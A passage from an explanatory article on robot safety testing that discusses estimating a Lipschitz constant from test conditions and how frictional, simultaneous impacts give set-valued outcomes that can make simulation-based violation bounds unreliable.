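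The engineer could instead estimate L from the steepest slope between pairs of tested conditions. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* suggests this for its own constants and includes the probability of an underestimate in the total error probability. The estimate is reliable only if the tests are dense enough, since the steepest observed slope can never exceed the true L. If the controller passes an obstacle on the left in one condition and on the right in a nearly identical one, the clearance may jump, in which case no finite L exists.

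### Robots that make contact

Contact can cause such jumps even if the controller is smooth. Halm and Posa (2019), in *Modeling and Analysis of Non-unique Behaviors in Multiple Frictional Impacts*, study simultaneous collisions at several points, which are common when robots walk or handle objects. The velocities after the impact depend on the order in which the impact forces act, which is generally unknown, so their model produces a set of possible velocities instead of a single one.

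*Set-Valued Rigid Body Dynamics for Simultaneous, Inelastic, Frictional Impacts* (2021) explains that a single impact can have more than one possible outcome if other parts of the robot are already in contact. This doesn't require two separate impacts at exactly the same moment, which is very unlikely. When a walking robot puts down its front foot, for example, the back foot may slide or stay still. A simulator that always produces the same one of these outcomes can show no violation even though the other leads to a fall, which makes the violation bound unreliable.

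Mechanical design can reduce this sensitivity. *A Propagative Model of Simultaneous Impact* (2017) relates it to the robot's geometry and configuration at the moment of impact. The paper optimizes two example systems to make the outcome less sensitive to small differences before impact, and simulations of one show a significant improvement. For the wheeled robot, avoiding contact is already the safety requirement, so the engineer can end each run at the first collision and measure the margin only up to that point. But the wheels still touch the floor, and a bump or a sudden loss of grip can change the robot's path abruptly.
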